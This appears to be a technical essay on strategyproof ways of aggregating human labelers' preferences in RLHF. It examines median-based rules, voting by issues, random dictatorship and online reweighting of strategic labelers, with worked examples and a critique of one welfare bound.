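The results so far concern a single decision per prompt, such as writing one answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend them to tasks with several steps, where each action affects what happens next. Labelers compare two complete sequences of actions, and the reward of a sequence is the sum of the rewards at each step. The algorithm stays the same, except that a policy's average features now depend on the situations it leads to. Theorem 5.1 gives a bound of the same form as the one in Theorem 4.1, proportional to √(d/n) and to the worst coverage of any policy. Its proof follows the same steps, so tilted ellipsoids cause the same problem.

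The constant grows very quickly with the number of steps H, because BL in the earlier formula becomes H × BL. If BL is 1, the factor is about 5 for one step and about 22,000 for ten. Small differences at each step can add up to a large difference between two sequences, and labelers then choose the better one so consistently that it is hard to estimate from their labels how much better it is. The hyperrectangle condition is also harder to satisfy, because an early action can limit which features are achievable later. For example, an assistant that books a cheap flight in the first step has fewer travel times to choose from in the next.

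Fitting a linear reward to one person's labels is a standard problem that computers solve reliably. With 4,096 features, the matrix Σᵢ has about 17 million entries for each labeler, which is large but manageable. The difficult step in computing the rule is finding the least favorable median. Any of the k labelers could supply the median for any of the d features, so there are up to k^d combinations. With 1,000 labelers and 20 features, that is 10^60, too many to check one by one, and the preprint doesn't give a faster method. Using separate intervals also solves this problem, because the developer then only has to sort the lower ends and the upper ends for each feature.

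Kleine Buening and colleagues published the rule at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, as a theoretical result without experiments or code. They therefore did not measure how much labelers could gain under the rule in practice, or how close a real system's features come to being independent.

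## What the median costs in welfare

Taking the median of labelers' reward parameters limits what they can gain by exaggerating, but the policy with the highest welfare is the one that is optimal for the mean. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the welfare lost by using the median and conclude that the loss disappears as the numbers of labelers and labels grow. Their argument assumes that the median approaches the mean, which is false when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority.

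### Two sources of loss

Their Theorem 4.2 applies when everyone labels honestly. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

suboptimality ≤ constant × √(d log(k/δ)/k) + constant × k × √((d + log(k/δ))/n) × C.

As before, there are d features, k labelers and n comparisons per labeler. C measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy, for the labeler whose comparisons cover it worst. Only coverage of the best policy matters here, whereas the limit on the gain from lying required good coverage of every policy.

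Without the constants, logarithms and coverage, the bound is √(d/k) + k√(d/n). The median term, √(d/k), is meant to cover the gap between the median and the mean, and it shrinks as the number of labelers, k, grows. The estimation term, k√(d/n), covers errors in the fitted parameters. It shrinks as each person labels more, but grows with k.

The two terms are equal when n = k³. Ten labelers would need to make 1,000 comparisons each to bring the estimation term down to the size of the median term, and 100 labelers would need to make a million each. If each labeler makes 1,000 comparisons, the bound is lowest with about six labelers and rises with each additional one. The theorem guarantees that the policy approaches the optimum only if the number of comparisons per labeler grows faster than the square of the number of labelers.

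Corollary 4.5 gives two special cases. With one labeler, the median term disappears and the bound is about √(d/n) × C, which matches known results for learning from one person's comparisons. No method can improve on √(d/n) in the worst case. When k labelers share the same reward parameter, the median equals the mean, so the median term also disappears, but the factor of k remains. The bound for 100 people who agree is therefore about 100 times weaker than for any one of them alone.

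The factor of k, the number of labelers, comes from the proof rather than from the rule. The proof replaces the true parameters with estimates one labeler at a time and adds up the largest change that each replacement could make to the median. But if every estimate of a weight is off by at most 0.2, the median is also off by at most 0.2, however many labelers there are. Applying this to each feature replaces the factor of k with at most √d, where d is the number of features, provided that features vary independently in the comparisons and all labelers see similar comparisons. With 100 labelers and 20 features, the factor falls from 100 to about 4.5, and the two terms are equal at about 2,000 comparisons per person instead of a million.

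Agreement among labelers still helps less than it should. Suppose everyone's true weight on a feature is 0.1 and the developer can estimate each person's weight to within 0.2. With many labelers, the possible medians run from about −0.1 to 0.3. Because this range includes both negative and positive values, the algorithm leaves the feature at 0. Adding more labelers who agree doesn't narrow the range. Pooled fitting would combine the labels of 100 such people, estimate the weight to within about 0.02 and set the feature to its maximum.

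### When labelers exaggerate

Proposition 4.3 extends the same bound to labelers who act strategically. It assumes that each follows a weakly dominant strategy, meaning a way of labeling that is at least as good for them as any other, whatever the other labelers do. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that such a strategy can only exaggerate a weight, not reverse its sign, because under a median a reversal could only hurt the labeler. They add that exaggeration can't reduce welfare, because it moves the labeler's confidence set away from zero and so makes the developer less likely to mistake the sign.

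Exaggeration can reduce welfare in particular cases, though. Leo, Mira and Sam had estimated weights on detail of 0.5, 0.15 and −0.6. If Sam's weight were −0.9 instead and the estimates were correct, the average weight would be −0.08, so less detail would be better overall. The developer would leave detail at 0 if Mira labeled honestly, giving zero welfare, but would set it to 1 if she exaggerated, lowering welfare to −0.08. This loss comes from following the median instead of the mean, so it belongs to the median term.

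The proof also doesn't show that a weakly dominant strategy exists. Because the length of a reward parameter is limited, a labeler who exaggerates one weight as far as possible has less room to exaggerate another. The best weight to exaggerate may depend on which features the other labelers disagree about.

### A majority that cares little

The median term relies on Lemma A.2, which assumes that labelers' reward parameters are independent draws from one distribution without heavy tails, such as any bounded distribution. The lemma bounds the distance between the median and the mean of these parameters by a term on the order of √(d/k), which approaches zero as k grows.

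Suppose a recipe chatbot has one feature, which measures how many allergy warnings it includes, from −1 (as few as possible) to 1 (as many as possible). Most people find the warnings slightly annoying, but people with allergies need them.

| | Weight on warnings | Utility if warnings = −1 | Utility if warnings = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of labelers | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 30% of labelers | 4 | −4 | 4 |
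| Average | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The median weight is −1, so the median rule removes the warnings and welfare is −0.5. Including them would have given welfare of 0.5, so the suboptimality is 1. This gap arises even though the developer knows everyone's parameter exactly and the single feature satisfies the hyperrectangle condition.

More labelers make this outcome more certain. If the developer recruits three people at random from this population, the median is 4 about 22% of the time. This falls to about 8% with eleven people and to less than once in 50,000 with 101 people. As the number of people grows, the distance between the median and the mean approaches 1.5, but the lemma implies it should approach zero.

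The mistake is in the proof's bound on the chance that the median lies at least a distance t from the mean. For the median to be that far below the mean, at least half of the labelers must be that far below it. The proof assumes that only a small share of the population is that far below, so a random sample would rarely include enough of them. That assumption fails here because 70% of the population is 1.5 below the mean.

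A correct bound needs a term that doesn't shrink. The mean and the median of any distribution differ by at most one standard deviation. When they have opposite signs, zero lies between them, so the mean is at most one standard deviation from zero. With limits of −1 and 1, the median rule then loses twice the size of the mean on that feature, which is at most two standard deviations.

The claim becomes correct if people's weights on each feature are distributed symmetrically around a center and enough people have weights near it. The sample median then approaches the mean at the rate the lemma gives. Symmetry alone is not enough, even though the population's mean and median can then both be at the center. Suppose half of the population has a weight of −0.9 on a feature and the other half 1.1. The distribution is symmetric around 0.1, but the median of an odd number of labelers is always −0.9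 or 1.1, with equal probability. However many labelers there are, the chatbot moves in the wrong direction on that feature about half the time.

The median rule uses only signs, so it picks the right policy whenever the median and the mean have the same sign, even if they differ in size. If the 30% had a weight of 2 instead of 4, the mean would be −0.1 and the median −1, so both would lead to fewer warnings. The median rule picks the wrong policy only if a minority that makes up a share g of labelers cares, on average, more than (1 − g)/g times as much as the majority. This threshold is 9 times for a minority of 10%, about 2.3 times for 30% and about 1.2 times for 45%.

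The abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings repeats that the algorithm converges to the optimal policy under "appropriate policy coverage assumptions", but doesn't mention symmetry or any other condition on how preferences are distributed. Coverage can't replace such a condition, because it concerns how much the comparisons reveal about each person, and in the allergy example the developer already knows everything.

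The same problem affects Corollary 4.6. Under the corollary, the approximation ratio is at least 1 minus a term on the order of √(d/k) when the best achievable welfare is a positive constant and labels are plentiful. But in the allergy example, the ratio is −1 for any large number of labelers.

### Why a strategyproof rule can't use strength of feeling

A different strategyproof rule wouldn't solve the problem, because none can depend on the overall size of a person's rewards. With a single feature, weights of 4 and 1 differ only in size, so a strategyproof rule can depend only on which people want more of the feature.

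Consider a second population that differs from the allergy example only in that the 30% have a weight of 1. The signs are the same, so a strategyproof rule chooses the same amount of warnings in both. Any amount above 0 makes welfare negative in the second population, any amount below 0 makes it negative in the first, and exactly 0 gives zero welfare in both. So no strategyproof rule can guarantee any positive share of the best welfare, even under the hyperrectangle condition, which rules out the elections that Kleine Buening and colleagues used to prove the 1/k limit.

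The median rule gives people no reason to exaggerate because it ignores how much they say they care. It therefore also gives no extra weight to people who really do care more. A person with an allergy can produce exactly the same labels as a person pretending to have one.

Random dictatorship has this weakness too. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that its welfare can be an arbitrarily small share of the best possible, whatever fixed odds the developer gives each labeler (Proposition 3). Their worst case also has a small group with a very strong preference and a large majority with a weak opposite preference. They did not find this pattern in their data on real preferences.

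A developer who has separate evidence about how much people care can use it without asking the labelers. Suppose medical evidence suggests that people who want warnings care about four times as much as people who don't. Warnings are then worthwhile if more than 20% of labelers want them. With 100 labelers, the developer can add 61 of Moulin's fixed ballots, all in favor of warnings, and take the median of the 161 values. The median is positive if at least 20 labelers want warnings. Labelers still can't gain by lying, because a report in favor of warnings can only make warnings more likely.

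In the allergy example, this rule includes the warnings and achieves the best welfare. But if the medical evidence is wrong and the 30% have a weight of only 1, welfare is −0.4 when 0.4 was possible. With fixed ballots, the result depends on the developer's judgment of how strongly people feel, which labelers can't manipulate but also can't correct.

### When the median is the best truthful estimate of a mean

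In *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016) asked how well a strategyproof rule can estimate the mean of a population. In their example, a building manager wants to set the thermostat to the mean of all occupants' ideal temperatures, while each occupant wants it as close as possible to their own ideal. Averaging survey answers gives occupants a reason to exaggerate, but taking the median doesn't.

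Accuracy here means mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true mean. If ideal temperatures follow a bell curve with variance σ² and n people answer, the error is σ²/n for the average and about 1.57σ²/n for the median (the exact factor is π/2 for large n). The manager therefore needs about 57% more people for the median to be as accurate. This is the kind of modest, shrinking loss that Theorem 4.2 describes, and it depends on the bell curve being symmetric.

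By Moulin's theorem, a manager who wants a strategyproof rule that treats people alike and stays within the range of their answers can choose only where to put the n − 1 fixed ballots. For symmetric distributions, the best placement depends on whether n is odd or even.

Suppose the manager knows the shape of the distribution but not its center. If n is odd, the ordinary median then has the lowest worst-case error of any strategyproof rule of this kind. Putting all the fixed ballots at 20 degrees would do better if the true mean were 20, but worse if it were far from 20.

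If n is even, there are two middle answers, and always taking the lower one is strategyproof. Adding a fixed ballot, at any temperature, never increases the average error and usually reduces it. For example, if the fixed ballot is at 19 degrees and the true mean is 21, the new median differs from the lower middle answer only when that answer is below 19. The new median is then higher, but at most 19, so it is closer to 21. If the fixed ballot is above the true mean, the same argument works with the upper middle answer, which by symmetry has the same average error as the lower one. The improvement is small when n is large.

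The ordinary median can do much worse when the distribution is asymmetric. Suppose the thermostat runs from 0 to 1, and 70% of people want 0 while 30% want 1. The mean is 0.3, but the median is 0. Caragiannis and colleagues studied a rule that spreads the n − 1 fixed ballots evenly between 0 and 1. When n is large, about xn of these ballots fall below a point x, along with the 0.7n answers at 0. The combined median is the point where these add up to half of all answers and ballots, so 0.7n + xn = n. This gives x = 0.3, which is the mean.

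Spreading the fixed ballots evenly doesn't always bring the result close to the mean. If half of the people want 0 and half want 0.5, the rule chooses 0.5, although the mean is 0.25. The squared error is 1/16, even with unlimited answers. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that no placement of the fixed ballots has a lower worst-case error as the number of answers grows without bound. The ordinary median's worst-case error is 1/4, reached when people split almost evenly between 0 and 1. In simulations with opinions drawn from bell curves cut off at 0 and 1, evenly spread ballots generally did better when opinions varied widely, and the median did better when they were close together.

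Spreading fixed ballots evenly would not fix the allergy example. If the developer spread them between −5 and 5, half would be for warnings and half against, so the 70% would still decide the sign of the median. A closer estimate of the mean doesn't help if its sign is wrong, because the rule acts only on the sign.

With linear rewards, a labeler also has no single ideal estimate, or peak. Any estimate above zero is equally good for a labeler whose weight on warnings is 4. The results on estimating a mean therefore don't apply to linear rewards, though they do apply to settings such as answer length, where each person has an ideal amount.

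### The price in simpler learning problems

Researchers have calculated exactly how much strategyproofness increases error in some simpler kinds of learning. They usually divide the rule's total error by the smallest possible total error, so 1 is perfect and, unlike with the approximation ratio for welfare, larger numbers are worse.

Suppose the system has to learn a single number from people who each want it to be close to their own number. If error is the plain distance, the median is strategyproof and has the smallest possible total error, so strategyproofness adds no error. If error is the squared distance, the mean has the smallest total error, and the median can have up to twice as much. For example, if half of the numbers are 0 and half are 1, the mean has an average squared error of 1/4, while a median of 0 or 1 has 1/2. The ratio is never higher than 2 because the median is always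 within one standard deviation of the mean. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) proves that in linear regression, where the system fits a line or plane to the data, no strategyproof rule can guarantee less than twice the smallest possible squared error.

The welfare loss is larger when each person supplies several data points. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia studied this case in *Incentive Compatible Regression Learning*, measuring error by absolute distance. They found a strategyproof rule with a ratio of 3 and proved that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower one. The rule replaces each of a person's points with the median of that person's points, then takes the median of the new values across everyone.

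The rule can go wrong. Suppose 101 people each have 101 points. For 51 of them, 51 points are 1 and 50 are 0, while the other 50 people have only zeros. Most people's median is 1, so the rule chooses 1. But only 2,601 of the 10,201 points are 1, so the total error is 7,600, compared with 2,601 for choosing 0. The ratio is about 2.9, and it approaches 3 as the numbers of people and points grow.

Dekel and colleagues also considered charging each person the total error that everyone else suffers. This would make the most accurate fit strategyproof for any measure of error, but it would not limit how much a person might have to pay.

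*Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (Balkanski and Zhu, 2024) summarizes similar results for classification, where n people disagree about how to label the same items and the system must choose from a fixed set of complete labelings. The best deterministic strategyproof rules have a ratio that grows in proportion to n, much like the limit on voting rules, while the best randomized ones have a ratio of 3.

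A ratio of 3 is possible because disagreement in classification behaves like distance. Suppose the system picks a person at random and uses their favorite among the available labelings. If that person disagrees with the best overall labeling on ten items, they disagree with their favorite on at most ten. The two labelings then differ on at most 20 items, so using the favorite instead of the best overall labeling adds at most 20 disagreements for anyone else. Averaged over everyone who might be picked, the total error is at most three times the minimum.

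Reward parameters have no such limit. In these simpler problems, every error counts the same for everyone. With linear rewards, one labeler can care four times as much about a data point as another, so a majority with weak preferences can outweigh a minority with much more at stake.

Balkanski and Zhu studied whether outside information could reduce the welfare loss. Their example is a retailer whose store managers predict demand for its products. Managers benefit from higher sales in their own stores, and there is evidence that they have misreported demand when a popular item was scarce. The central warehouse often has its own rough forecast, which the managers can't influence.

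The rule for learning a single number adds copies of this forecast to the data as fixed ballots, then takes the median. One copy for every three data points guarantees a ratio of 2 if the forecast is the best possible number and 5 if it is arbitrarily bad. Three copies for every five data points improve the first guarantee to 1.5 but worsen the second to 9. No deterministic strategyproof rule can offer a better combination when the range of possible numbers is large. Outside advice helps much less for classification with three or more labelings. Any strategyproof lottery that guarantees a ratio below 3 when the advice is right can have a ratio that grows in proportion to n when the advice is wrong.

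## Voting on each question, or picking a labeler at random

The median rule in effect holds a majority vote on each feature, so it works only if a policy can set every feature independently. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead decide each question separately. They work out which of two responses each labeler would prefer, then let either a vote or a randomly chosen labeler decide. If the developer knows everyone's reported preferences, both rules are exactly strategyproof, even when every question trades one feature for another.

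In the first version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues judged that misreporting is not yet a major issue for chatbots, but expected it to matter more as algorithms make more consequential decisions. Two of their four test cases involve such decisions, namely who gets a donated kidney and where surplus food goes.

### A menu that nobody can enlarge

By their Lemma 2, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it works as though each labeler were choosing the policy they like best from a menu set by the other labelers' reports.

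Suppose Hana, Joel and Petra, from the earlier example, take a majority vote between answer A, which has some detail and some reassurance, and answer B, which has more detail and no reassurance. Hana and Petra prefer B, and Joel prefers A. Since Joel and Petra disagree, Hana's vote decides the result. Her menu contains both answers, and she gets B. Petra is in the same position. Joel's menu contains only B, because the other two outvote him. Each person therefore gets their favorite answer from their own menu. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) likewise describes a voter under majority voting as able to choose between yes and no only if the others have not already produced a majority.

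To prove the lemma, first suppose that a rule gives each labeler their favorite policy from a menu they can't change. A lie can only get them another policy from the same menu, which they like no better. Conversely, for any strategyproof rule, we can define a labeler's menu as every policy they could get by changing only their own report. Honesty is at least as good for them as any lie, so an honest report gets them their favorite policy on that menu.

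The median rule fails this test in the example. Hana's menu includes A, which results if she reports honestly, and B, which results if she claims not to care about reassurance. She prefers B, so reporting honestly gets her a worse outcome than lying would.

The lemma doesn't show how to build a strategyproof rule. Such a rule must choose a single policy that is every labeler's favorite from their own menu, and most ways of combining reports don't do this.

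Menus can also help people see that a rule is strategyproof. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, studied systems that match applicants to institutions. Participants often misreport even when honesty is best for them, possibly because they don't realize it is. In the simplest system, applicants take turns in a fixed order, and each gets their favorite remaining place. Nobody can affect what is left when their turn comes, so lying clearly can't help them. A developer could similarly tell each labeler that the other labelers determine which outcomes are possible, and that the labeler's own answers pick the best of those outcomes for that labeler.

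### Votes that ignore strength of feeling

Wojtowicz and colleagues call their main family of rules voting by issues. Each question offers two responses. The developer uses each labeler's reported reward parameter to compute which response they would prefer, and records +1 for the first or −1 for the second. A function f turns these votes into a number between −1 and 1, and the system gives the first response with probability (1 + f)/2. An extra vote for a response must never make it less likely, and a unanimous vote must make it certain.

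Many rules meet these conditions. Suppose 60 of 100 labelers vote for the first of two responses. Under majority rule, the system always gives that response. If f is the average vote, the system gives it 60% of the time. If the developer requires a two-thirds majority for the first response, the system never gives it. The developer can also use different rules for different questions, such as requiring a large majority before a chatbot leaves out a safety warning.

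Their Theorem 2 states that all these rules are strategyproof. The argument is the same as for pooled fitting without noise. Voting for the response you like less can't help you on any question, and an honest report casts your best vote on every question at once.

Exaggeration has no effect, because doubling a reward parameter doesn't change any vote. In the earlier example, Vera's lie outweighed ten other labelers. Under voting by issues, she votes for B whether she lies or not, the other ten vote for A, and majority rule gives A. Picking a labeler at random gives A ten times out of eleven, which yields 92% of the best possible welfare on average.

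Jennings and colleagues trace voting by issues to the economists Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti, and show that strategyproof rules for single-peaked preferences can be written as voting by issues. For example, if three people want answers of 100, 150 and 350 words, the median is 150. Majority votes on a series of yes-or-no questions about word limits give the same result, because only one person accepts a limit of 100 words but two accept a limit of 150.

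People can't vote on every question a deployed system receives, so the developer has to predict their votes. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) calls this virtual democracy. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system of this kind, for dilemmas involving self-driving cars. The system learned the preferences of 1.3 million people from their answers on the Moral Machine website and combined those preferences whenever a new dilemma came up.

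### What replaces the hyperrectangle condition

The hyperrectangle condition requires that a policy be able to add detail without giving up reassurance. Voting by issues requires only that the answer to one question not restrict the answer to another, which is usually true of separate questions. If one answer to a question is more detailed but less reassuring than the other, each labeler votes for the one they prefer overall. Hana already votes for B, which she prefers overall, so she can't gain by lying about reassurance.

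This doesn't necessarily raise welfare. In her example, majority rule picks B, which gives an average of 0.55, the same as her lie produced under the median rule. Answer A would have given 0.60. Majority rule gives Joel's strong preference for A no more weight than Hana's slight preference for B.

The rules also assume that what a labeler wants on one question doesn't depend on the outcome of another. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) describes a voter who wants ham on a pizza only if it also has pineapple. If she doesn't know how the pineapple vote will go, she can't tell how to vote on ham. A labeler who mainly wants a chatbot to use the same units in every answer has a similar problem. Linear utility excludes such preferences because it adds up a separate utility for each answer.

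If utility is linear, the developer can also predict votes on new questions from answers to old ones. If the features leave out something that matters, the predictions can be wrong, and labelers can gain by lying. Suppose a labeler wants detail in medical answers but not in recipes, and the only feature is detail. Honest labels on recipes lower the weight the developer fits to detail, perhaps enough to reverse the predicted vote on medical answers. A labeler who cares more about medical answers would then gain by pretending to like detailed recipes.

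Voting by issues works only for choices between two responses. With three or more, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem again rules out most voting methods, though picking a labeler at random remains strategyproof. A chatbot can write any number of answers, so someone has to decide which two go to a vote, and labelers can't vote for an answer that isn't offered. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response that reflected traditional values. When they asked the models for four responses representing diverse values, the share rose to 60%.

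### Predicting votes from noisy labels

Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the developer knows each labeler's reported parameter. If the developer has to estimate it from few labels, labelers again have a small incentive to exaggerate.

Suppose Ruth compares 45 pairs of answers, preferring the more detailed answer by 0.4 in each, and the developer predicts her vote from whichever kind of answer she marks more often. If she labels honestly, she marks the more detailed answer about 60% of the time, and the developer has about a 9% chance of getting her vote wrong. She can eliminate that risk by marking the more detailed answer every time. With 480 comparisons, the risk under honest labeling is less than one in 10,000, so she has almost nothing to gain from exaggerating.

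This incentive is much weaker than under pooled fitting, where exaggerating increases Ruth's influence no matter how many labels she provides. Here, exaggerating only makes the developer less likely to misjudge what she wants.

### One model in place of a lottery

Random dictatorship can give some labelers a higher chance of being picked than others. Each labeler's expected utility is the same whether one labeler is picked for all the questions or a new one is picked for each question. Random dictatorship is therefore equivalent to voting by issues with f equal to the average vote, weighted by each labeler's chance of being picked.

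Labelers don't need to know their odds of being picked, but those odds must not depend on what they report. If the developer gave better odds to people who agreed with the majority, for example, labelers would have a reason to imitate the majority. Setting the odds also gives the developer considerable power. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that developers using ordinary RLHF already set the odds implicitly when they choose who labels.

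Implementing the lottery directly could mean training a separate model for each of thousands of labelers. Theorem 3 shows that one reward parameter can replace all of these models, provided the system samples its responses with the BTL probabilities.

Suppose the only feature is detail, and 75% of labelers want more of it while 25% want less. Users ask two equally common questions. The two possible answers differ in detail by 1 on one question and by 3 on the other. A single model with a weight of about 0.45 on detail gives everyone the same utility as picking a labeler at random.

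| Difference in detail | Chance of the more detailed answer under the lottery | Chance under the single model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 61% |
| 3 | 75% | 80% |

Compared with flipping a coin, the lottery adds 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1 unit of detail over the two questions. The single model adds about 0.11 × 1 + 0.30 × 3, which is also 1, up to rounding. Labelers with linear utility care only about this total. The single model therefore gives each person the same expected utility as the lottery, although it doesn't give each answer with the same probability.

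The developer can find the right parameter by predicting every labeler's vote on every question, treating the predicted votes as labels, and fitting one reward model to all of them in the ordinary way. If this model samples its answers, it gives everyone the same expected utility as the lottery, by the earlier result on pooled fitting. Using predicted votes instead of the noisy labels removes the incentive to exaggerate, apart from the small effect on estimation.

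If every labeler wants more detail, the system should always give the more detailed answer. No finite weight can make it do so. But a large enough weight can give every labeler any share below 100%, such as 99%, of what they would gain from the system always doing so rather than flipping a coin.

The single model also depends on the mix of questions. If users ask only the question with a difference of 1, the model gives the more detailed answer 61% of the time instead of 75%. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not know the mix in practice. Predicting everyone's votes as each question arrives would avoid the problem but would take more computation.

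### A strong minority and a weak majority

Like the median rule, voting and random dictatorship don't account for how much people care. Suppose 10% of the recipe chatbot's labelers have allergies, and each warning reduces utility by one unit for the other 90%. The table shows average welfare relative to flipping a coin over whether to include the warning.

| Benefit of a warning to the 10% | Best possible welfare | Welfare if a random labeler decides |
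|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| 100 | 4.55 | −3.64 |
| 1,000 | 49.55 | −39.64 |

Including the warning is always best here, but a random labeler includes it only 10% of the time. The loss grows without limit as the minority's need increases. The 1/k guarantee doesn't apply, because people who do worse than under a coin flip have negative utility on this scale.

In this example, the developer could avoid the loss by giving people with allergies better odds, but by Proposition 3, no fixed odds work for every set of preferences. Suppose the chatbot answers equally many questions about desserts and soups. A warning is worth 10 to the minority on desserts but only 8 on soups, and is still worth −1 to everyone else. On average, a warning is then worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 on desserts and 0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 on soups. The best policy includes warnings only on desserts, which gives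 a welfare of 0.05.

But no labeler wants that policy. The minority wants warnings on both and the majority wants them on neither. If the chance of picking someone from the minority is p, welfare is (p − ½) × 0.1 on desserts and (p − ½) × (−0.1) on soups. These sum to zero for every p, so random dictatorship achieves none of the possible gain. Majority rule leaves out both warnings and also achieves none of it.

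The loss from random dictatorship is small when people want similar things. By Proposition 6, it is at most the average distance between labelers' reward parameters and the mean parameter, multiplied by the average size of the difference between two responses.

### Four sets of real choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated this loss using choices people made in earlier studies. In the kidney data, people chose which of two patients should receive a transplant, based on features such as years of waiting and expected years of life gained. In the food data, 19 people involved with 412 Food Rescue, a program that distributes donated food, each made 45 choices between possible recipients. The trolley-problem data came from Moral Machine users who had answered between 100 and 500 questions.

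The chatbot data came from Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues collected in five countries. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the 2,387 people with at least 20 comparisons. They used a language model to convert the responses into numbers and reduced these to 15 interpretable features.

For each dataset, they fitted a separate BTL reward parameter to each person's choices. They treated the comparisons in the data as the questions the system would face and calculated each person's utility under four kinds of rule: maximizing average welfare, pooled fitting, random dictatorship with equal odds, and a rule that limits how much anyone can lose. The table shows the share of the best possible gain over coin flipping that random dictatorship failed to achieve.

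| Dataset | Features | Welfare loss | Average majority margin | Accuracy on held-out choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 15 | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 7 | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 20 | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The majority margin is the share of people who prefer the more popular option minus the share who prefer the other. A margin of 0.66 means a split of 83% to 17%. The loss was smaller in datasets with larger margins, though four datasets are too few to establish a general pattern.

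Much of the loss can come from sometimes giving the less popular answer. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response, 20% prefer the other, and everyone cares equally. Always giving the popular response is best, with a gain over coin flipping of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Random dictatorship gives it 80% of the time, for a gain of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which is 60% of the possible gain. This percentage equals the margin of preference, 80% − 20%.

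When people's preferences differ in strength, the share achieved is still an average of the margins, but it gives more weight to questions with more average welfare at stake. A margin counts as negative if the majority prefers the response with lower welfare. For kidney allocation, this weighted average is 0.84, well above the unweighted average of 0.66. The other datasets show a similar difference. People therefore tended to agree more on the questions where the choice most affected average welfare. Proposition 3 describes the opposite situation, in which a minority's strong preferences almost cancel the majority's weak ones.

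Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a related explanation. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good but disagreed about how much they mattered. In the other two datasets, they often disagreed about which features were good as well. This doesn't fully explain the results, since the loss was larger for food distribution than for chatbot responses. The majority margin puts all four datasets in the right order.

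The trolley result is the least reliable. The fitted preferences correctly predicted only 60% of held-out choices, and they often gave the wrong choice a high probability. Their average penalty, using the same −log P as in fitting, was 1.005, while predicting 50% for every choice would have given 0.69. A rule that relies on predicted votes would often misjudge what these people wanted. These errors can also make a population look more divided than it is, so the true loss could be quite different from 41.8%.

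The assumption of linear utility fit the data better. Kidney allocation was the only dataset where adding squared features improved both accuracy and the average penalty. If people's true preferences had included the squared terms, a developer who ignored those terms when maximizing average welfare would have lost 1.1% of the best possible welfare for kidney allocation and at most 4.0% in the other datasets.

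The study measured welfare under honest labels, so it didn't test whether people would try to manipulate the rules. The chatbot questions may also be more divisive than ordinary ones, because Zhang and colleagues generated the responses to represent diverse values.

The average losses also hide differences between people. When choices were nearly deterministic, utility varied less from person to person under random dictatorship than under maximizing average welfare or pooled fitting. But in the chatbot data, all three rules left some people worse off than flipping a coin for every answer would have. Harm-bounded alignment, the fourth rule, prevents this by maximizing average welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen minimum. It reduced average welfare, mainly because of a few people who would otherwise have fallen below the minimum. It also isn't strategyproof, because it uses the strength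 of people's reported preferences.

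## Changing labelers' weights over repeated rounds of feedback

The rules so far use labels collected once, with no later evidence to check them against. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) studies a developer who collects labels over many rounds and later sees which responses users preferred. The developer can then give more weight to labelers whose predictions were accurate. This makes honesty the best strategy for labelers who want more weight, but not for those who want to change the system's responses.

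### Scoring labelers against later outcomes

In each round, which might last a week, the system generates pairs of responses to a batch of prompts. For every pair, each of N labelers reports a probability that the first response is better. The developer takes the weighted average of these probabilities and trains the policy on it without fitting a reward model. The developer then releases the policy and observes which response in each pair users preferred, coded as 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

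Everyone starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the developer computes

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × mean squared error),

where the error is the difference between the reported probability and the outcome, and α is a small constant. Labelers want the largest possible total weight over all rounds.

Suppose a labeler thinks there is a 70% chance that users will prefer the first response. If she reports r, her expected squared error is

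0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = (r − 0.7)² + 0.21.

If a labeler believes the probability is 0.7, honestly reporting 0.7 gives her an expected squared error of 0.21, the lowest possible value. Reporting 1 gives 0.30, and reporting 0.5 gives 0.25. Her new weight decreases linearly with her squared error, so honesty also maximizes her expected weight. If she regards the rounds as independent, honesty maximizes her expected weight in every later round too.

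Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, had already shown this for forecasters who want a high weight. They also showed that squaring the error matters. If the developer used the distance between report and outcome without squaring it, the same labeler would expect an error of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1, so she would exaggerate.

Unlike the earlier rules, this one also rewards effort. A labeler who doesn't read the responses can do no better than report 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25. One who reads carefully enough to be 90% sure, and is right to be that sure, has an expected error of 0.09.

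### Regret relative to the best labeler

Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, which is the total squared error of the weighted average minus that of the labeler who did best over all T rounds. Suppose one of five labelers is always certain and right, while the other four are always certain and wrong. In every round, a plain average is then off by 0.8, which gives a squared error of 0.64, and the median has a squared error of 1. The best labeler's error is zero, so regret per round stays at 0.64 for the plain average and 1 for the median, however many rounds there are.

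Under the new rule, the four labelers lose weight until the fifth decides almost everything. Hao and Duan prove that with α = (2/3)√(2 ln N / T), total regret is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). It therefore grows no faster than √T, and average regret per round approaches zero as T grows.

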